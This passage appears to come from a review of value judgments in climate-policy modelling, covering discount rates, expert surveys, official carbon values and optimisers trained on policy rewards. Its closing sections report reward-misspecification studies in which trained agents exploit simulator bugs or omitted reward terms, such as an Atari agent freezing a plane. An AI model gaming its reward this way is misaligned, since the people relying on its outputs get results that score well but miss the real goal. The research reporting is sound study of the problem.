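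Even a well-designed analysis covers only the assumptions and ranges that somebody wrote down. Saltelli and his co-authors therefore proposed sensitivity auditing in their 2012 paper, which extends the checks to how people choose and use a model. It has seven rules:

1. Check whether anyone is using the model mainly for rhetorical effect.
2. Look for hidden assumptions.
3. Check whether anyone has understated the uncertainty in the inputs to make the result look firm.
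4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Be transparent enough for others to reproduce the results.
6. Make sure that the model addresses the right problem.
7. Analyse the main question with all the assumptions varying together.

One example is a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause about half a case of childhood leukaemia a year. Reviewers identified 35 assumptions behind it, and those expected to influence it most also had the weakest support. The most problematic assumptions came from other disciplines and had entered the calculation before the model ran.

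The range chosen for an assumption can itself be wrong. A safety model for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, assumed that water seeps through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Traces of an isotope from atomic bomb tests later pointed to a rate of around three metres a year. Sampling within the original range could not have revealed the mistake. It took a measurement to find it, and no equivalent measurement exists for ρ.

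### Probabilities for value assumptions

A Sobol index requires a probability for every value of every input. Van der Wijst and his co-authors acknowledge that ρ, the damage function and the socio-economic scenarios have no underlying distribution, so they gave each listed value an equal probability to calculate the shares. For damage, these probabilities stand in for knowledge that researchers might one day have, but it is unclear what it would mean for a ρ of 0.1% to have a probability of one third.

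The probability assigned to a 0.1% rate could mean several things. For someone who thinks that ethical questions have right answers, it could be their confidence that 0.1% is the right rate. It could also be the share of experts who favour that rate, or the chance that a government will adopt it. Evidence for one of these quantities isn't evidence for the others. For example, if a third of experts favour a rate, that doesn't make it one-third likely to be correct. Saltelli (2016) presents a procedure in which stakeholders and outside reviewers help define the distributions. This makes the choice more open and may make it more legitimate, but it doesn't determine which of the three quantities the participants should estimate.

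If none of these meanings applies, the probabilities are only weights the analyst chose, and the variance shares depend on them. The main results of van der Wijst and his co-authors allow a rough test. They made the medium cost of cutting emissions 3.4 times as likely as the low or high cost, because they had percentiles for the cost, but gave the three values of ρ equal weight. Giving ρ the same uneven weights would reduce its variance by about 44%. If interactions are ignored and the values have evenly spaced effects, its share of the variance in the best temperature would fall from 15% to about 9%. If the three costs had equal weights instead, their share would rise from 14% to about 23%, well above ρ's 15%. Either change would swap second and third place, so their order depends on the choice of weights.

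Economists who match their discount rate to market returns choose ρ and η together, so a higher η goes with a lower ρ. Drawing the two independently also includes pairs that none of these economists would defend, and those pairs add to the variance. If the analyst lets the two vary together instead, the variance no longer divides neatly between them.

A variance share is still useful without a real probability behind it. It measures how much the model's output depends on an input, given the stated values and weights, and how much narrower the results would become, on average, if somebody fixed that input. Fixing the damage function requires learning more about the world. A government can fix ρ by choosing a value, which would narrow the range of recommendations without providing any more evidence that they were right.

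How much a recommendation varies also differs from how much loss a mistake causes. In the abatement model with steadily rising costs, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the chosen policy and the best one, so an input that causes most of the variance in the best policy also causes most of the expected loss. This need not be true for yes-or-no decisions, where an input can cause nearly all the variance in the social cost of carbon without changing whether a given regulation is worth having.

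Researchers can avoid assigning probabilities to value judgments by varying only the factual assumptions and reporting the results separately for each ρ. Van der Wijst and his co-authors do this in part, by showing the best temperatures for each ρ side by side. Readers can then see how uncertain the advice is for someone who has settled on an objective, and whether the advice for different objectives overlaps. Cai (2025) notes in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that no sensitivity analysis gives policymakers a single robust answer when nobody can assign probabilities. For such cases, the econometrician Edward Leamer proposed that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful, a standard that Saltelli and his co-authors quote in their paper on auditing. With medium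 or high damage, the case for a 2 °C limit over no policy comes close to meeting that standard, but the range of best temperatures, from 1.1 to 3.5 °C, is too wide to meet it.

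## Discount rates that experts recommend and governments use

A range of discount rates is easier to defend if experts on discounting would recommend the rates in it. In a 2001 survey, Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for a single rate to use on climate policy, and their answers averaged about 4%. Those answers couldn't show why the economists disagreed, because a 4% rate can come from impatience, concern about inequality or an optimistic growth forecast.

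### What economists and philosophers recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje asked about each component separately. They identified 627 expert economists and received 197 replies. Each economist recommended a discount rate, after inflation and without any allowance for risk, for effects more than 100 years away. They also gave values for ρ, η, growth and the interest rate, the range of discount rates they would be comfortable recommending, and the weight ethics should have relative to market returns. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. The table gives the median answers.

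| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Pure rate of time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Inequality aversion (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on ethics | 70% | 80% |
| Number who answered each question | 173–182 | 10–14 |

The economists' rates varied, with a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points according to Cai, but many of the economists would accept a rate other than their own. About 77% were comfortable with 2%, and more than nine in ten accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. That range is narrower than the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's rates, but a benefit a century away is still worth seven times as much today at 1% as at 3%.

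Most of the economists recommended a discount rate that differed from the rate that the Ramsey rule gives for their own ρ, η and growth forecast. The survey averages of 1.1% for ρ, 1.35 for η and 1.7% for growth imply a rate of about 3.4%, more than a percentage point above the average recommendation of 2.27%. The medians do fit the rule, which hides the mismatch. One respondent reported using an extended version of the rule that allows for uncertainty and gives a lower rate. A model that takes only ρ and η from the survey therefore doesn't reproduce the discount rates that the economists recommended.

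Both professions recommended 2.27% on average, and a statistical test found no difference between their answers. But only 11 philosophers answered that question, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. The acceptable ranges are somewhat better evidence, since all but one of the philosophers who gave a range included 2% in it.

Nearly half of the 29 philosophers who replied gave no numbers, and many of the written comments were objections to reducing fairness between generations to parameters in a formula. One philosopher set a parameter at zero for wrongful harm to future people, such as climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else, a distinction that the Ramsey rule can't represent. The agreement on 2% is therefore only among people who were willing to answer in those terms.

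Even among them, the agreement depends on growth. The philosophers' lower median ρ reduces the discount rate and their higher median η raises it. These effects cancel when consumption grows by about 1.7% a year, so both groups' medians give a rate of 2.2%. If growth stopped, the philosophers' rate would fall to 0.075% and the economists' to 0.5%. Preventing $1,000 of damage in 100 years would then be worth about $928 today at the philosophers' rate and $607 at the economists'.

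### The experts' values in an updated DICE

Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, published in 2020, used the economists' answers to calculate climate policies. They ran DICE once for each of the 173 economists who had given both a ρ and an η. Before doing so, they changed several factual assumptions in the 2016 version:

- They replaced the carbon cycle and corrected how quickly the temperature responds to emissions.
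- They raised the damage from 3 °C of warming from 2.1% of world output to 6.7%.
- They assumed lower emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide.
- They let the world remove more carbon dioxide than it emits from 2050 onwards, instead of from the middle of the next century.
- They limited how fast emissions can fall.

The resulting social cost of carbon for 2020 ran from $17 to $520 a tonne across the middle 95% of the economists, a thirtyfold range. Warming in 2100 varied less, from 1.2 to 2.2 °C across the middle two thirds. The best policy kept warming in 2100 below 2 °C for 76% of the economists and below 1.5 °C for 32%.

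Nobody asked the economists about targets, so these percentages don't mean that they endorsed the UN targets. The percentages also depend heavily on the factual changes. In the next table, the second row shows the median temperature from the 173 separate runs, and the third shows a single run with the median ρ and median η.

| Discounting | Warming in 2100, original DICE (°C) | With new climate science and damage (°C) | With all changes (°C) |
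|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (ρ 1.5%, η 1.45) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Median of the economists' runs | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Economists' median values (ρ 0.5%, η 1) | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Hänsel and colleagues found that changing the discounting had a larger effect than any other single change. Replacing Nordhaus's values with the median ones lowers the best temperature by 1.1 °C in the original model, compared with 0.8 °C for the new damage estimate. But the factual changes together lower it by 1.5 °C with Nordhaus's discounting, and switching to the median values then lowers it by only another 0.6 °C.

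One of the factual changes is a lower path for other gases, which comes from a scenario where the world is already pursuing strong climate policy. DICE takes this path as given, so the strictest target becomes easier to reach without counting the cost of cutting those gases. With the median ρ and η, this change alone lowers the best temperature from 1.7 to 1.5 °C. The support for staying below 2 °C is therefore stronger than the support for 1.5 °C.

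The social cost of carbon also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. The median result of the economists' runs is $101 a tonne, while a single run using their median values gives $208. For the philosophers, the same two methods give $112 and $219, though no philosopher in the survey held the median pair of values. Hänsel and colleagues cite voting theory in support of both methods, so someone still has to choose between them after the survey.

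The mismatch with the Ramsey rule also affects these results. DICE uses only the economists' ρ and η, so the runs probably understate how much many of the economists would spend on cutting emissions.

### Reweighting published estimates

Richard Tol's *Meta-emulation* applies expert preferences to the published literature instead of to one model. His database contains 14,152 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 446 papers. Modellers tend to choose a ρ of exactly 0%, 1%, 1.5% or 3%, while the experts' answers are more spread out. To correct for this, Tol multiplied the effect of ρ estimated in his regression by the gap between the ρ used in the literature and the ρ that experts recommend.

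Using the preferences from Drupp and colleagues' survey of experts raises the median estimate by $21 a tonne of carbon, or about $6 a tonne of carbon dioxide. Since lowering ρ by one percentage point raises the median by $66, the experts' average ρ must be only about 0.3 points below the literature's. The philosophers' answers raise the median by $56. The experts' values for η make no significant difference. Combining all of Tol's alternative sources, including laboratory experiments on impatience and a survey of damage estimates, raises the median by $29 a tonne of carbon and the 95th percentile by $139, though the second figure has a standard error of $105.

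These changes are far smaller than the jump from $82 to $208 in the updated DICE, mainly because the starting points differ. Hänsel and colleagues started from Nordhaus's ρ and η, which discount the future more than most of the economists' values do, whereas the average paper in Tol's database was already close to the experts' values. Tol's method also uses only the average of the experts' answers for each parameter, so the correction would be the same whether the experts agreed on that average or were deeply divided around it.

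### The official American value

A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that an American agency could not treat the benefit of cutting carbon emissions as zero when it set fuel economy standards. The Obama administration then formed an interagency working group, which published its first social cost of carbon in 2010. The group averaged the results of three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, separately at discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. Its central estimate, which used the 3% rate, was $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars.

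Later figures are for different emission years and in different years' dollars, so the table gives the approximate damage from a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars.

| Year of estimate | Value ($) | Discount rate | Damage counted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 32 | 3% | Worldwide | First estimate |
| 2013 | 53 | 3% | Worldwide | Newer versions of the models |
| 2017 | 7 or 1 | 3% or 7% | United States only | Scope and discount rate |
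| 2021 | 51 | 3% | Worldwide | Return to the earlier method |
| 2023 | 190 | 2%, falling over time | Worldwide | Discounting, climate science, damage and growth forecasts |

The increase of nearly two thirds in 2013 came entirely from changes to the models, because the working group kept its discount rates and its worldwide scope. Between 2013 and 2021, small corrections lowered the figure slightly.

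The drop in 2017 came from a change in the objective. The first Trump administration disbanded the working group, and its agencies began counting only damage inside the United States. Excluding damage elsewhere cut the value from $50 to $7 in 2018 dollars at an unchanged discount rate of 3%, according to a 2020 comparison by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies also reported results at 7%, and Nesje and colleagues note that moving from 3% to 7% reduced the value by another factor of seven. Together, the two changes cut the value from about $50 to about $1 without any new finding about the climate.

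The scope of the estimate is partly a value assumption, because it decides whose losses count, but both sides have also used factual arguments. Supporters of the worldwide figure argue that if the United States counts the damage it does abroad, other countries are more likely to cut their own emissions, which benefits Americans. An administration that cared only about Americans could still use a value well above $7 if it accepted this argument.

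The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed both facts and values in its 2023 revision. A rough way to separate them is to compare results at 2.5%, since both the 2021 and the 2023 estimates include that rate:

1. Under the old method, lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% raises the value from $51 to $76.
2. At 2.5%, switching to the new method raises it from $76 to $120.
3. Under the new method, lowering the rate from 2.5% to 2% raises it from $120 to $190.

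The two cuts to the discount rate multiply the value by about 2.4, and the new method multiplies it by about 1.6. The cuts therefore account for roughly two thirds of the increase on a proportional scale. Their share is probably a little higher, because the new 2.5% rate falls over time while the old one was constant.

The EPA defended its 2% rate mainly with evidence that real interest rates on government debt had fallen since the earlier guidance. Someone who thinks market rates should determine the discount rate can therefore regard the whole revision as a factual update. For someone who chooses ρ and η on ethical grounds, lower interest rates are much weaker evidence for a lower discount rate. The 2% rate also matches the economists' median recommendation, and New York State had already adopted it. According to Nesje and colleagues, the switch from 3% to 2% raised the state's carbon value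 from $40 to $125.

Courts have considered the government's estimates of climate damage several times but have not settled which discount rate is right. In 2016, an appeals court upheld an efficiency standard for commercial refrigerators that relied on an estimate of worldwide damage. In 2020, a federal court in California rejected the use of an estimate of only domestic damage to justify repealing a methane rule. A judge in Louisiana blocked the Biden administration's estimates in February 2022, but an appeals court suspended his order within weeks. The appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because the states that sued had not shown that the estimates themselves harmed them.

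### The position since January 2025

President Trump disbanded the working group again on his first day back in office in January 2025, and withdrew its estimates. In a memorandum that May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly requires it. Leaving the damage out of an ordinary cost-benefit total has the same effect as valuing it at zero. The administration also restored general guidance from 2003, with standard discount rates of 3% and 7%, in place of a 2023 version that used 2%.

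In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, on which it had based most of its climate rules. The agency argued that the finding had exceeded its legal authority, not that the science was weak, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Rescinds 2009 Endangerment Finding and Repeals Vehicle GHG Standards* (2026). In September the EPA dropped most limits on carbon emissions from power plants. In late October the administration announced that it would also rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, according to *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

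The administration has also tried to change a factual input. In September 2026 the White House proposed amending the 2023 National Climate Assessment to keep the highest-emission scenarios out of federal work, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026). Climate scientists already considered the main one implausible and planned to retire it from the next international report. Critics objected mainly to rewriting a finished assessment without consulting the people who wrote it. Lower baseline emissions generally reduce estimated damage, so the proposal would tend to lower a social cost of carbon even if the objective stayed the same.

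### Did decisions follow the number?

In *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (2015), Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined the economically significant federal regulations issued since 2008, mostly rules with an effect of at least $100 million a year. For each rule that valued carbon, they checked whether including that value changed how the agency's preferred option compared with the status quo. It generally did not, and they found little evidence that the social cost of carbon had affected policy choices.

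Many of the rules that used the carbon value were efficiency standards for appliances and vehicles. Such a rule can pass a cost-benefit test on fuel savings alone, and it would then pass with any positive carbon value.

The result covers only completed rules, so it misses any proposals that agencies dropped, or never drafted, because the carbon value was too low. Agencies may also have adjusted how strict a rule was without changing whether it beat the status quo. The official values at the time were much lower than $190, so repeating the test with the 2023 figure could give a different answer.

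The decisions of 2025 and 2026 are more recent evidence, though nobody designed them as a test. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA scraps power plant emissions limits in sweeping rollback* (2026) cites a former Biden administration official's estimate that the power plant decision could add up to 5.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. Multiplying that by the official values for 2020 gives a rough estimate of the damage, which ignores when the emissions occur: about $1.1 trillion at $190 a tonne, $300 billion at $51, $40 billion at $7 and $6 billion at $1. The choice of objective could therefore decide whether the savings from the repeal exceed the climate damage. But the administration had already told agencies not to value the damage, so a carbon value is unlikely to have guided the decision.

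### One project at several British rates

The British government uses one standard discount rate across most public spending, so the choice of rate affects much more than climate policy. Stefania Cerruti, in a commentary for the Centre for Economic Transition Expertise at the London School of Economics, compares two hypothetical projects. Each costs £100 a year for five years and later returns £100 a year for 15 years. For the project whose benefits start in the second year, the ratio of benefits to costs is 2.02 at the official 3.5%, 2.29 at Stern's 1.4% and 1.85 at 5%, so it is worth doing at all three rates.

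If the benefits start in year 50, the verdict on the project depends on the discount rate. The next table includes Cerruti's three results and two more that were calculated the same way, using rates that Freeman and Groom recommended to the Treasury in 2026.

| Discount rate | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 |
| Official rate: 3.5%, then 3% after year 30 | 0.44 |
| Recommended standard rate: 3%, then 2.5% after year 30 | 0.57 |
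| 1.4% | 1.17 |
| Recommended rate for social insurance: 1.5%, then 1% after year 30 | 1.27 |

The ratio reaches 1 at a constant rate of about 1.7%. At the economists' median of 2% it is 0.85, so the project would narrowly fail. However, Cerruti's published costs correspond to six yearly payments instead of the stated five, and with five payments the ratio at 2% rises to 1.01. When a project is this close to the threshold, an ordinary cost error can matter as much as a disputed value.

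The official rate comes from the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending. Until 2003 the Treasury based the rate on the return the money could earn in the private sector. It now uses the Ramsey rule with a ρ of 0.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%, and adds 1% for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%. The Treasury lowers the rate to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that.

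The independent review by Freeman and Groom recommended starting at 3%. They cut the growth forecast to 1.5%, which on its own lowers the rate by half a percentage point, and subtracted another half point for the possibility of rare economic disasters. They also raised η to 1.25, in line with recent evidence and expert opinion, which adds back about 0.4 points. This gave 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, surveys and other countries' guidance. They kept the extra 1%, bringing the total to 3%, but justified it as an allowance for the risk that a project's benefits will be low when the economy is weak. The reduction from 3.5% to 3% therefore comes entirely from factual assumptions, since the change in η raised the rate.

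The lower rate for social insurance applies to projects that pay off most when society is doing badly, such as preparations for a pandemic. People value the benefits more when they are poorer, so Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point for risk, whereas they add a full point for a standard project. In the example, reclassifying the project this way raises its ratio from 0.57 to 1.27. The verdict therefore depends on how the Treasury classifies the project, and that classification could become as contentious as the rate itself.

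HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which accompanied the February 2026 edition of the Green Book, used a discount rate of 3.5%. According to the American radio station WDEZ, the Treasury has since said it will cut the rate to 3% and promised full details in the budget of 28 October 2026.

Freeman and Groom also recommended that officials stop testing how results change with the discount rate. Officials appraising very long-term projects must currently repeat the calculation with a ρ of zero. Freeman and Groom argue that a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. They would instead show the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately. This would stop departments from choosing whichever rate favours their project. But a minister who sees only the ratio of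 0.57 would not learn that the project passes at 1.4%, and could not easily work that out from a list of undiscounted amounts. The review itself calls long-term appraisals "hypersensitive to the choice of the discount rate".

### Choosing a rate to suit the policy

A government that has already decided on a policy can choose a discount rate that makes the policy look worthwhile. When it does, a match between the rate and the policy doesn't show that the appraisal influenced anyone. Each time the White House has changed parties since 2017, the new administration has changed the official US carbon value in the direction that favoured its climate policy. Administrations may have chosen the value to suit their plans, but the same pattern would appear if the parties sincerely disagree about how much foreigners and future people matter. Neither explanation fits the 2013 increase in the carbon value,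 which came from new versions of the models with the objective unchanged.

The British review also began with complaints about results. According to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*, stakeholders were concerned that the rate "unfairly undermines" schemes whose benefits arrive far in the future. Freeman and Groom recommended a lower rate, but they rejected a special discount rate for large "transformational" projects and asked for a fuller analysis of each one. Cerruti, who favours a ρ of zero and a lower rate overall, also opposes a special rate because it would make the long-term environmental costs of all other projects look too small by comparison.

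Expert surveys make it harder for a government to choose any discount rate it likes, since a rate of 7% for effects a century away would need a better defence than "experts disagree". But surveys record opinion, which may not show that an objective is right. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Freeman and Groom helped to run both surveys, worked on the updated DICE and then advised the Treasury, so the agreement between these sources supports a rate near 2% less strongly than agreement between independent teams would.

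## Experiments with optimisers trained to choose policies

A trained optimiser searches for policies itself, so changing its objective can lead it to a policy that nobody had proposed. Officials who appraise a project at several discount rates, by contrast, still choose among options already drawn up.

### From a policy question to a reward

To answer a policy question with reinforcement learning, researchers have to supply a set of actions, a simulator that predicts what each action leads to, a reward and a discount factor. The system starts by acting more or less at random and gradually shifts towards actions that led to higher total discounted reward.

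GCAM-Gym, whose fixed weights appeared earlier as an example of hidden value judgments, sets up this problem for a global carbon price. Its simulator, GCAM, links the world's energy, land, water, economy and climate. At seven five-year steps between 2025 and 2060, a system sets a price from zero to $1,000 a tonne of carbon dioxide. Each step earns

Reward = −0.40 × W² − 0.30 × 10C − 0.15 × G − 0.15 × 5J

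Here W is warming above 1.5 °C, and C is carbon tax revenue as a share of output. G measures inequality in emissions per person between five world regions, on a scale from 0 to 1. J is the rise in electricity prices since the previous step, after an allowance of 5%. The score is the plain sum of the seven rewards.

The weights alone don't show how much each item counts, because the formula also multiplies cost by 10 and price jumps by 5. The score falls by about 0.13 if warming in 2060 is 2.26 °C instead of 2 °C, if a carbon tax raises revenue equal to 4.3% of output in a single step, or if electricity prices jump once by 22%. The sum doesn't treat generations equally, even though it has no discount rate, because it stops in 2060 and leaves out any later warming.

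### How a zero carbon price scored well

Zhang and colleagues gave this reward to seven systems and ran each one ten times. The table shows the results when the systems received feedback without delay. Each score is the average of the middle half of a system's ten runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

| System | How it chooses prices | Score | Runs that met 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Varies the best schedules from each batch | −0.708 | 10 |
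| Bayesian optimisation with a language model | Starts from the model's schedules, then predicts what to try next | −0.847 | 10 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning | −0.850 | 0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Predicts what to try next from earlier scores | −0.900 | 10 |
| Random search | Draws rising schedules at random | −0.918 | 8 |
| Language-model agent | GPT-5.6 Sol picks each price in turn | −1.045 | 6 |
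| Fixed schedules | Tries three preset schedules | −1.229 | 0 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) set a carbon price of zero at every step of every run. Warming reached 2.26 °C, yet PPO scored higher than the language-model agent, which met the target in six runs, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which met it in all ten.

A policy that misses the 2 °C target can score higher than one that meets it, because the target is not in the reward. Zhang and colleagues used the target only to count successes afterwards. The reward's penalty for warming rises smoothly from 1.5 °C, so a policy earns no bonus for finishing just below 2 °C. A zero price raises no revenue, so it has no recorded cost, while a policy that meets the target may lose more on revenue and electricity prices than it gains on temperature.

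The cost term is also a poor measure of cost. A government can return tax revenue to households, so the revenue is not lost output. If a high price drives emissions to zero, revenue also falls to zero, and the formula shows no cost however expensive the cuts were.

The reward doesn't fully explain why PPO chose a price of zero, though, because CMA-ES found schedules that scored higher and met the target in every run. PPO had trained only on a simplified stand-in for GCAM, and the results don't show whether its choice came from errors in the stand-in or from inadequate training. CMA-ES could also try 24 schedules in each run, while the language-model agent had three attempts, so the agent's low score is weak evidence about how well language models can do this task.

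A software defect makes all these scores uncertain. GCAM-Gym's routine for checking whether the simulator had solved its equations also altered the simulation. For one policy found by Bayesian optimisation, the recorded temperature in 2060 was −0.66 °C with the check and 1.96 °C without it. The carbon dioxide concentration was 114 parts per million with the check and 468 without it. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing the check was only a diagnostic test, so 1.96 °C is not a validated figure either.

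Oddly, the only fixed schedule that ran to completion resulted in 2.42 °C, more than the zero price did. This may be another sign of the defect, but it could also be because burning less coal removes particles that cool the air.

Zhang and colleagues could not determine how the defect affected the ranking of the systems. Rescoring the winning policies would not be enough to find out, because most of the search methods had used the faulty scores to choose which policies to try next. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a reward can favour inaction than about what the carbon price should be.

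It also doesn't measure sensitivity to the reward weights, which stayed the same in every reported evaluation. GCAM-Gym records each part of the reward separately, so a researcher could rescore the saved policies with other weights. That would rank those policies, but it would not show which policies the systems would have found if they had searched with the other weights.

### Three causes of changed advice

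A trained optimiser may change its recommendation because it has a different objective, because optimisation was incomplete or because the simulator was wrong. Only the first cause shows that the advice depends on values.

Researchers can detect some incomplete optimisation by scoring every policy on every objective. If the search has worked, the policy trained for an objective scores at least as well on it as any other policy does. PPO's zero price fails this test on the recorded scores because CMA-ES found a higher-scoring policy under the same reward. A policy that passes could still be far from the best, because every other policy in the comparison could be too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that convergence in macroeconomic applications usually means only that training stopped changing the policy, without proof that it is optimal.

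Simulator errors are harder to separate because optimisation can select for them. A policy that triggers a favourable error gets a high score, so the search is likely to keep it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in an Atari game for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible. Some agents learned to trigger a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. More training on the same simulator would not remove an error like this, so researchers have to inspect the behaviour or test the policy in a different simulator.

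### Tax schedules under two welfare functions

The AI Economist, a system built at the software company Salesforce, is an early example of training the same planner on different objectives. In its main simulation (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, *The AI Economist*, 2021), four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade and build houses. A planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn to maximise their own welfare while the planner learns to maximise social welfare, so the planner has to allow for workers who change their behaviour to avoid tax.

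Zheng and colleagues trained the planner on two social welfare functions. One averages the workers' welfare, with more weight on those who earn less. The other multiplies equality of wealth by total production. The two objectives led to similar tax schedules with four workers, but with ten, they led to different patterns of rates on low and middle incomes, and taxes were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times production.

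The objective also changed the ranking of two existing tax systems, a simplified American federal income tax and one that used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula always did better on weighted average welfare, but the American tax often did better on equality times production, especially with ten workers.

Incomplete optimisation could explain part of the difference between the learned schedules, since the planner and the workers keep adapting to each other during training. Zheng and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the planner in a one-step economy where theory gives the best tax, and the planner found nearly the same schedule. The larger simulation has no such check, though its results are averages over several training runs, and the learned taxes beat the alternatives on both objectives.

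Facts about the simulated economy could also change the advice, even when the objective stayed the same. In one set of tests, ten workers traded under fixed rules on a map that water divided into a half rich in resources and a poorer half. When the planner maximised equality times production, it taxed high incomes at a lower rate than low incomes if the two most skilled workers started in the rich half, and at a higher rate if they didn't.

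These comparisons show how far the schedules move, but not the regret. Zheng and colleagues also caution that their results are not ready for use in real tax policy.

### Discount factors in a small economic model

Few experiments have varied the discount factor. Rawat's survey calls sensitivity to it "essentially unexamined" in reinforcement learning for macroeconomics and reports that no paper has tested it across the realistic range.

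*Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (Vrizzi and O'Neill, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to a model of the Doughnut, the economist Kate Raworth's idea of a range of resource use that meets people's basic needs without exceeding environmental limits. The model has one social indicator, one environmental indicator and two policy settings, consumption and efficiency. The possible settings form a grid of 100 squares. The reinforcement-learning system started far from the Doughnut and had to reach it one step at a time, going around barriers that stood for very bad outcomes.

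The researchers trained the system with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per step, and report that the choice plays a key role. The route is long, and the rewards near the start don't indicate which way to go. A reward ten steps away counts for 0.001 of its value at a factor of 0.5 and 0.107 at 0.8. The system picks actions at random, with higher odds for those it values more, so a difference of 0.001 barely affects its choice. A low discount factor can therefore make the system fail to find later rewards, as well as prefer early ones.

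The experiment is weak evidence about ethical discounting. Its steps don't represent a set number of years, and if each one were a year, its two discount factors would imply annual discount rates of 100% and 25%, far higher than any defended in the climate debate.

The scoring rule is more informative about weights. A policy gets a positive score only if both indicators are above their thresholds, so a good result on one can't compensate for failing the other. As long as both weights are positive, changing them can alter the ranking of policies but not which ones are inside the Doughnut. That depends on the thresholds, so the dispute over values becomes about where to set them rather than how to weight the indicators.

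### Scoring a building controller with new weights

Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, measured more clearly what happens when the reward's weights change after training. They trained heating and cooling controllers for buildings in five cities. The reward penalised energy use with weight w and discomfort with weight 1 − w. They set w to 0.1 during training, then rescored the finished controllers at other values.

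The learned controllers made buildings more comfortable but used more energy than the default settings. Their advantage over the default is

(1 − w) × comfort gained − w × extra energy used

It reaches zero when w equals the comfort gain divided by the sum of the comfort gain and the extra energy. In London and New York, the comfort gain and the extra energy were about equal, so the default became better once w passed roughly 0.5. In Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore, the comfort gain was much larger than the extra energy, so the default became better only at a higher w.

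The formula also gives a rough estimate of the loss. London's controller beat the default by 0.92 points at a weight of 0.1. If the comfort gain and the extra energy are equal, this advantage shrinks steadily to zero at 0.5 and becomes a loss of 0.92 points at 0.9. As in the earlier models of linear choices, picking the wrong controller lowers the score very little near the weight at which the two score the same.

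Yu and colleagues did not retrain the controllers at each weight because that would have taken too much computation. The reversal therefore shows the danger of keeping a controller after priorities change, but not that learning is worse than the default at high energy weights, since a controller trained at 0.9 would probably use less energy. JUSTICE, a climate-policy framework, avoids this limitation by training a separate policy for each of 100 sets of weights.

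The same study shows how much the learning method can matter when the objective stays fixed. In London, three algorithms trained on the same reward scored −7.65, −11.12 and −12.10. The best one could choose any temperature setting within a range, while the others had only eight combinations of settings. Its lead over each of the others is several times the 0.92 points by which the best controller beat the default, although the two comparisons come from different tests. A team that tried only a weaker algorithm might have concluded that the default was better and wrongly blamed the weights.

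The gain also depends on the default. The gain was largest in Singapore, where the default would start cooling only at about 107 °C, so the air conditioning never came on.

### Wrong rewards in a pandemic simulator

Pan and colleagues wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulators, trained systems on each one, and scored the resulting behaviour with the reward they had defined as true. They repeated the training with larger neural networks to see whether better optimisation made the faults more harmful.

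One simulator models the spread of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the system receives test results and can tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions, which have five levels. The true reward penalises health, economic and political harms.

When Pan and colleagues left the political cost out of the reward, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the rules were strict when the public could see few signs of infection. Beyond a certain network size, the true reward dropped sharply. Giving too little weight to health had no such effect.

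The other simulators showed a similar pattern. As networks grew, wrong weights lowered the true reward in one of the four cases tested. Leaving something out, measuring it differently or measuring it only in some places lowered the true reward in four of the five cases. This fits the theorems on omitted attributes, but nine hand-made examples are a small sample, and the result for weights depends on how wrong they are. In the Atari game, a weighting error that did no harm as networks grew lowered the true reward after longer training.

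Whether the pandemic result counts as a failure depends on a value assumption. Someone who thinks public health policy should ignore political cost would prefer the larger network's early restrictions. Those restrictions score worse in the experiment only because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true reward.

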